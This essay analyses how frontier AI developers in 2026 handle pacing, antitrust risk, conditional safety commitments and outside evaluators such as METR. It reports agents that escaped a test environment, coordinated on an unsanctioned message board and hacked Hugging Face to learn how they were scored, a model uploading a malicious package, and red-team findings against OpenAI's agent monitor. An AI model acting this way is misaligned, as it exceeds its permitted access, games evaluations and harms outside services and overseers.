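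AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for much more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they wanted a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration called "moat-digging." Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reports that Ferguson had already said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

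Most of the Chamber's contributors also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

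Guidance only covers what officials will do, though, so private plaintiffs can still sue. By September 21, nine days after the leading companies' chiefs had endorsed a slower pace, someone had filed a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a claim that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers. The claim may well fail, since public statements of support aren't necessarily an agreement. But it shows how quickly talk of slowing down can lead to a lawsuit, and a favourable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't have prevented this one.

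### Legal caution or mistrust?

Companies that don't cooperate may fear the law, their rivals or both. Their stated reasons don't settle which, because blaming the law is more polite than admitting mistrust of a rival.

The two causes also work together. In the starting case of the two-company game, *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, and the trust threshold is 67 percent. Customers can claim damages mainly if both companies actually hold back, so legal risk lowers *a*, the value of mutual cooperation. An expected legal cost of 1 reduces *a* to 9 and raises the threshold to 80 percent. A company with 70 percent trust would then race, though it would have cooperated without the legal risk. Either a change in the law or more confidence in its rival would be enough to make it cooperate. A cost of 3 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, where no level of trust is enough.

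Legal risk can also lower trust. Companies that fear a lawsuit avoid discussing their release plans, so they learn less about one another's intentions. Courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so companies can't easily write a joint delay into a contract and must rely on each other's word.

Looking at steps that the law clearly allows can help separate the effects of antitrust law from those of mistrust. OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their 2026 agreement to test each other's models, even though it covered only released models. Antitrust law is an unlikely reason, but mistrust is only one of the other possible reasons. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 tests also left out unreleased models. But a company that wanted to hide its next product from a rival would also have left them out, so the omission doesn't favor either explanation.

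Legal doubt seems to slow cooperation without stopping it when companies want it badly enough. When the three companies began exchanging information on distillation, they were reportedly unsure how much antitrust guidance let them share, but they went ahead at least to some extent. Unlike other sharing that raises the same legal doubt, this protected their revenue.

OpenAI's Lehane said the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle, while Anthropic's chief executive had asked for legal permission to coordinate a slower pace. Both could be right, because they were talking about different steps. If so, competition law explains little of the gap in information sharing and testing, but it probably explains much of why there are no formal joint delays.

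A developer could show that the law was its main obstacle by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan for a matched delay. The request would be fairly credible evidence, because a company using the law as an excuse would risk getting approval and losing that excuse. If Congress passes the Banks–Schiff exemption and sharing clearly rises on the subjects it covers, that would suggest legal concerns had been holding companies back. No change would suggest a different obstacle.

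### Could trust become collusion?

So far, more trust has mostly looked like a good thing, except when a company races because it expects others to be careful. Customers and smaller competitors have another reason to fear it, because enough trust for companies to slow down together is also enough for them to run a cartel.

Members of the Trump administration and some investors make this argument. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could lock in their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but added that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. From a different political direction, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,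 call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

The planned standards body raises a similar worry because it would decide which models count as frontier models and what tests they must pass. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this would make it harder for newcomers, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta and many open-model developers aren't expected to face evaluation in the first round, which spares them the cost but may leave their competitors to write rules that apply to them later. One of the Chamber's contributors points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

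In Fudenberg and Koh's model of continuous competition, firms lose money by slowing down together because α, the gain from a firm's own progress, is larger than β, the loss from its rival's progress. If β were larger, the firms would want to slow down together even if AI were perfectly safe. The collusion objection amounts to a claim that β is larger, or that a slowdown is profitable in some way the model leaves out.

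Nobody has measured either number. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that better models bring in new customers as well as moving them between companies, which favours α. But the model leaves out what racing costs in chips and data centres. A joint slowdown would save some of that money, so a company that spends heavily just to keep its place could easily profit from one. Critics can worry about this without thinking that Amodei or Altman is lying, because an agreement can protect both the public and the companies' margins.

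A good reply is that a lead is hard to preserve while other companies can still catch up. Chinese developers are unlikely to join a voluntary pause, as Olson notes, and many American businesses already use their cheaper open models. A slowdown among American companies alone would probably shrink their lead. The objection would be stronger if the same companies also persuaded the government to restrict Chinese models, because a pause combined with a barrier against everyone outside it would look much more like a cartel. Olson thinks an attempt to control AI could lead to such restrictions.

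A safety pause would be harder to use as cover for something else if it met Felstead's conditions: a specific danger, a time limit and outside review. An agreement would be safer still if any developer could join on the same terms, or if it left companies free to compete on price and on the products they already sell. By these standards, Amodei's request for a general permission to coordinate pace is harder to defend than a permission for one six-week delay after a particular finding.

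Some critics oppose both private agreements and regulation. Sacks has dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Without an agreement or a regulator, each company can only hold back alone and hope that the others follow. Neither a cartel nor a lasting slowdown could easily form that way. One of the Chamber's contributors would prefer the government to regulate frontier models before release, because the companies would then not need to agree among themselves.

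## Do developers make their own restraint depend on rivals?

A company that holds back on its own, without an agreement or a regulator, can still limit its losses if rivals race. It can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back only as long as rivals show similar restraint. In the starting case of the two-company game (*a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 4), a company needs 67 percent trust before it holds back. If it notices a quarter of the way through that its rival is racing, and then races too, it gets 0 for that quarter and 4 for the rest, so *b* rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

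A developer that includes an escape clause in its commitments may not trust its rivals enough to hold back without one. This is fairly weak evidence of mistrust, because such clauses are easy to add and lawyers favor them. The restraints that developers accept unconditionally are better evidence of how much they trust their rivals.

### Escape clauses in the written policies

The most generous promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

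However, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Altman would have to judge another company's values good enough to let it win the race, and in February he was calling Anthropic's advertising dishonest. Because the leading companies are a few months apart, he could also nearly always say that nobody was clearly ahead. OpenAI had less to lose by making the promise in 2018, when it was well behind Google.

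The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with rivals that are careless. It sets the safeguards OpenAI requires for models that could do severe harm. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
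- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to back that up.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The accompanying summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics seized on the line. The worry is that a promise to be careful only if others are careful stops applying just when the public needs it.

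As worded, the clause lets safeguards fall, but not indefinitely. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10. OpenAI and a second company are at 8, and a third releases a dangerous model at 3. If everyone had OpenAI's clause, the two careful companies could drop to 4. The third couldn't use it to go lower, because both of the others would still be above it. The levels would stop falling, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for the rest. The condition about overall risk would prevent most of this if OpenAI applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

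Google DeepMind attaches a similar condition in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 version, it argues that some protections lose much of their value to society unless every developer of comparable models adopts them. It presents these protections as recommendations to the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them. If four developers each wait for the other three to adopt a safeguard, none of them will adopt it.

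### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception, but only in a footnote. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The main commitment was much firmer. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on February 24.

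Anthropic says in the policy that "a collective action problem" drove the change. By its account, the old version committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, although the footnote had left it some room. The company now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that the world could be less safe if one careful company paused while others continued without strong protections. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quotes a board member who wanted to avoid being tied to the mast.

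Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was giving up all hard commitments. He said it would instead make arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic and decide that the benefits exceeded the risks. He still thought it more honest to break the promise openly than to do so quietly later or rewrite the policy just before a release.

Game theory gives Anthropic a better defence than its critics allow, but only if its promise to hold back takes effect when rivals are careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that holds back whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to do the same, since they can exploit it without consequence. A company that holds back only if they do gives them a reason. According to TIME, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders both consider it the leader of the race and think the risk of catastrophe significant.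 Rivals can't trigger that promise by slowing down, and they can end it by catching up.

### Which safeguards are worth adopting alone?

Whether it makes sense to wait for rivals before adopting a safeguard depends on the danger. The argument for waiting is sound for theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google's stronger security achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a less secure company.

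Anthropic's point about total risk is correct, but the argument is much weaker when a developer's own systems cause the harm, because the total includes that developer's share. If each of four developers has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18.5 percent. If one developer removes its own risk and the other three change nothing, the total falls to about 14.3 percent, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

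A company can still think that dropping back would do more harm than its own share of the risk. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post, gave a hypothetical in which the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. In that case, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

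If Anthropic had a 40 percent chance of winning the race, racing would give a 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68 percent chance of a good outcome, against 60 percent if it stopped. That gain disappears if Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals enough to lower everyone's odds by 8 points. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and nobody knows by how much. Any company that thinks it is the most careful can make the same calculation, and most founders of the leading developers started out thinking that about their own company.

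### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

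OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes limits the company placed on its own work and does not make them conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When it published the post on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

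Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers use (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents.

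About two weeks before that disclosure, Anthropic had said publicly that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast with OpenAI "a bit of a script flip". OpenAI is unlikely to have been responding to Anthropic's pause, since it may not have known about it, and each company stopped because of its own faults.

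The companies made these real sacrifices without waiting for rivals, but the sacrifices are very weak evidence about trust. A company whose agents are breaking into other firms' computers has strong reasons, including lawsuits and angry regulators, to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

### Amodei's three steps

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should decide the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause, while OpenAI argued that "democratic governments", not "private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not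 start one. The signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to behave as if the break-in had happened to it.

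He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so extra time would have been wasted. He thinks current models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once and alone, and asked governments to require it of the others.
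2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, partly for antitrust reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

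The only step he took alone involves evaluators, who don't stop a company from training, so it doesn't in itself reduce Anthropic's lead time. The steps that would slow Anthropic down depend on rivals, governments or both.

### How the rivals answered

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He was already open to slowing down. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by training more slowly, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers instead.

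According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman replied that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, and he warned against a few companies holding all the power. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. This was a clear change from June, when the company had wanted governments to decide. On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

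Two days later OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI had also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised a record $81 billion.

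Musk and Hassabis agreed in September that development should slow, but neither seems to have announced a delay of his own. In January, Hassabis had already made his support for a pause conditional on every competitor joining. After Anthropic dropped its pledge, Semafor reported that Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested no company could slow down without regulators. Musk's companies have published the least to judge him by.

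The federal government offered little help with the steps that required its action. Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. A promise that depends on a law requires nothing of a company until the law passes.

OpenAI did match the one step Anthropic had taken alone. On November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's reply, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

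### November 30, 2026

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. He still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". Alongside the proposals he announced what Anthropic would do without waiting for a law:

- It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.
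- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones.
- It will not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improve.

OpenAI published its own principles hours later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They also want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would be a far larger restraint than six weeks, but it concerns systems nobody has yet built and depends on other developers agreeing to it.

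Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful for judging trust because its proposal for legislation has a wait of 60 to 90 days for the same kind of restraint. The company will therefore accept alone only about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if the law also bound its rivals. Fear of losing ground to rivals is the most likely explanation for most of that gap. Part of it may have other causes, since Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and people who propose laws often ask for more than they expect to get.

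### What each promise costs

The table sorts the promises by what they depend on.

| Promise | Kind | Size of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: help a careful rival that is about to build AGI | Conditional on the rival being safety-conscious | Its place in the race |
| OpenAI, 2025: keep its safeguards at the set level | Conditional on matching | Limited, since it may fall to just above a careless rival |
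| Google DeepMind, 2025: adopt the protections in its framework | Conditional on matching, for some of them | Not stated |
| Anthropic, until February 2026: pause if protections aren't ready | Nearly unconditional, with an exception for careless rivals; since withdrawn | No upper limit |
| Anthropic, from February 2026: delay if it leads and the danger is significant | Conditional on rivals being behind | At most its lead |
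| OpenAI, August 2026: pause reinforcement learning | Unconditional | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026: pause some training | Unconditional | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026: pause training of its latest models | Unconditional | Open-ended, until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026: embedded evaluators | Unconditional | Some secrecy, but no lead time |
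| Anthropic, September 2026: joint limits on the rate of progress | Conditional on matching and partly on law | Perhaps a year or two of progress |
| Anthropic, September 2026: international limits | Conditional on governments | Not stated |
| Anthropic, November 2026: delay pretraining | Unconditional | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait before using new models for research | Unconditional | 14 days per model |
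| Anthropic, November 2026: the same kind of wait for everyone | Conditional on law | 60 to 90 days per model |
| Anthropic, November 2026: hold back general releases | Unconditional | Sales, until its filters improve |
| OpenAI, November 2026: limits on superintelligence | Conditional on matching | Not stated |

The promises that would delay a company by a year or more, or lose it its place in the race, are all conditional. Anthropic's old promise to pause came closest to being unconditional, but Anthropic withdrew it before it had ever led to a long pause. The delays companies have accepted unconditionally either last days or weeks, or have no fixed length but end when the company itself is satisfied.

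### Do firms give up only what costs little?

The November delay fits this reading least well, because Amodei says no incident forced it. He calls six weeks "very substantial", and a delay that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now bring roughly as much progress as twelve did then.

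Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). They modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which is about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay and about 3 percent of a three-month lead. The postponement could plausibly be much shorter than the delay because pretraining is only one stage of the work. While it waits, Anthropic can keep running smaller experiments and use its chips for later stages of training.

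The forecast estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not what Anthropic loses, and a company can lose customers to a rival's newer model without changing that date. Investors don't seem to have expected a heavy loss, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the company had been listed for only eleven days, and other news may have moved the price.

Anthropic also chose a good moment to delay. Dearnaley points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, a rival had in effect already matched Anthropic's delay, even though the delay was unconditional on paper. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages anyway. A third replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay.

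Holding back general releases is more likely to be a financial sacrifice, because new models bring in revenue. The same is true of OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing, although a company can have many reasons to wait for a better price. On the whole, the evidence favours the view that firms acting alone give up only what they can afford, though outsiders don't know what any of these decisions cost.

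### Or are these first steps to build trust?

A company trying to build trust gradually would also make small sacrifices, so their size can't show whether trust is being built. Their pattern over time is better evidence. If companies are building trust, their sacrifices should grow, rivals should reciprocate, and each company should make its own sacrifices easy to see.

Anthropic's steps have grown from evaluators in September to a delay in November. Amodei describes the November measures as "first steps" towards following his proposed law voluntarily. OpenAI responded to the evaluators with the same measure, which is the clearest sign of reciprocity between the two. As of December 5 it hadn't matched the delay, but it had had less than a week to do so. Visibility is the weakest point, because Amodei announced the delay after deciding on it, when part of it had probably passed, so no rival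 could have started at the same time.

Kydd's theory of reassurance suggests how much the delay could achieve. In the two-round version, if trust is 0.2, the opening step must be worth 0.4 to 0.67 times as much as what follows. If the stakes grow in proportion to time, a six-week delay is a suitable opening for a joint delay of 9 to 15 weeks. It is far too small an opening for a year-long slowdown, since it is only about 12 percent as long. An insincere leader would willingly give up six weeks to persuade its rivals to give up a year. These figures rest on invented payoffs, but they suggest that the step after a six-week delay should be perhaps twice as long, not ten times.

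By this standard, Amodei's plan lacks a step between measures that Anthropic can take alone and common limits that need the whole industry and some help from governments. A natural next step would be for Anthropic to offer a longer delay that took effect only if OpenAI or Google DeepMind announced one of the same length. The offer would show how far Anthropic is willing to act on trust in its rivals, and it would force them to accept or refuse in public. However, antitrust law is one reason not to make it.

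Anthropic's history may make rivals cautious. It promised in writing to pause if it had to, then withdrew the promise when it judged that its competitors would not do the same. A rival that believes what Amodei says about race dynamics should expect him to end any new restraint for the same reason. OpenAI's escape clause gives rivals reason to expect something similar from OpenAI. Each company has told the others that how careful it is depends partly on how careful they are. This could hold both to a high standard or let both become less careful, depending on what each can see of the other.

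## Can outside verification take the place of trust?

Developers that base their own level of caution on that of their rivals need to know how cautious those rivals are. For now, they mostly have to take each other's word for it. Verification would let them check each other's conduct independently, and if it worked well enough, even developers that thought poorly of one another could cooperate.

### What a rival would need to see

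Anybody can test a released model, but it is harder to see what a company does before release. A rival would want to know how capable the company's internal models are. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points to the date when a model became available to most of a company's employees. From that date, a new model can help build its successor, while outsiders who follow product launches still see the previous generation.

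Rivals would also want to know what a company is training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. A simpler check might be enough between companies. For example, someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could probably confirm quickly whether it has started pretraining its next model.

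Some promises are easier to check than others. Checking Anthropic's 14-day wait takes only two dates, while checking its promise on general releases requires someone to judge whether its misuse filters are good enough.

A rival could often exploit the same evidence that would reassure it, because records that prove a company has slowed down may also show how it trains its models. Gan cites a similar argument about states by Coe and Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector could avoid this problem by examining everything and telling outsiders only the verdict.

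### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would assess a company's models and training, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six employees of the nonprofit METR equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators must know how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's values, and must not hold equity in the company they assess.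 Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information before publishing.

The banking precedent Amodei cites is stronger than what Anthropic has set up. American bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see a bank's records, and can back their findings with orders and fines. A bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, so rival banks learn little from them, while METR publishes its findings.

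Legal power doesn't guarantee results either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

The best test of deep access so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It ran from August 12, a month before Amodei's proposal, to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

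Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team agreed that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing them gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up by October.

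METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

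Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, since a way to double the rate of progress is about the most useful thing a rival could learn. But those rivals are the companies a verified promise is supposed to reassure. They know METR's verdict, but without the evidence they have to trust METR to believe it.

METR's access gave the public information that Anthropic hadn't. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

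In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected of future models, so the review may not have changed its mind, but the timing suggests that it might have.

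METR also published its review late, on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing breaks down when rivals see each other's moves too late. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait are both much shorter than sixteen weeks, so a rival relying on such a review would learn of a broken promise only after the promised period was over. Permanent on-site evaluators could report within days if the company let them publish that fast.

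### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors learn much of what they know from a company's own staff, who have to feel free to talk. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI allegedly dismissed them for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

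On October 8 the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

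Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and says OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

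These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share information he wasn't allowed to share, and a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds awkward. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the information was, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

The dismissals are a problem for verification whichever side is right. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will surely say less. A written rule on what staff may share, with someone outside the company to settle disputes, would help more than general assurances that staff may speak.

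METR kept working with OpenAI. According to its *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week exercise on October 22, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. In November OpenAI included METR among its four embedded evaluators.

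### Would rivals accept the inspector?

Olson reports that industry sceptics consider METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic "a non-starter for competitors". SE Gyges (2026) makes the case in a hostile but detailed essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

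METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers are Anthropic investors. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Gyges suspects that a later Coefficient Giving grant reached METR through the RAND Corporation, but admits having no proof that this was intended.

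Two of the essay's other objections seem harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can look at only a small part of what Anthropic does. And Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

METR says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, and all five have given it tokens, so METR has little reason to favour Anthropic because of them. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly, concluding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that the danger from automated research was very low. This criticism concerned the report's central conclusion, whereas a friendly reviewer trying to look independent might make only small ones.

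OpenAI's choice of METR only partly answers the sceptics. OpenAI accepts inspection by METR, but cooperation also depends on whether it believes what METR reports about Anthropic.

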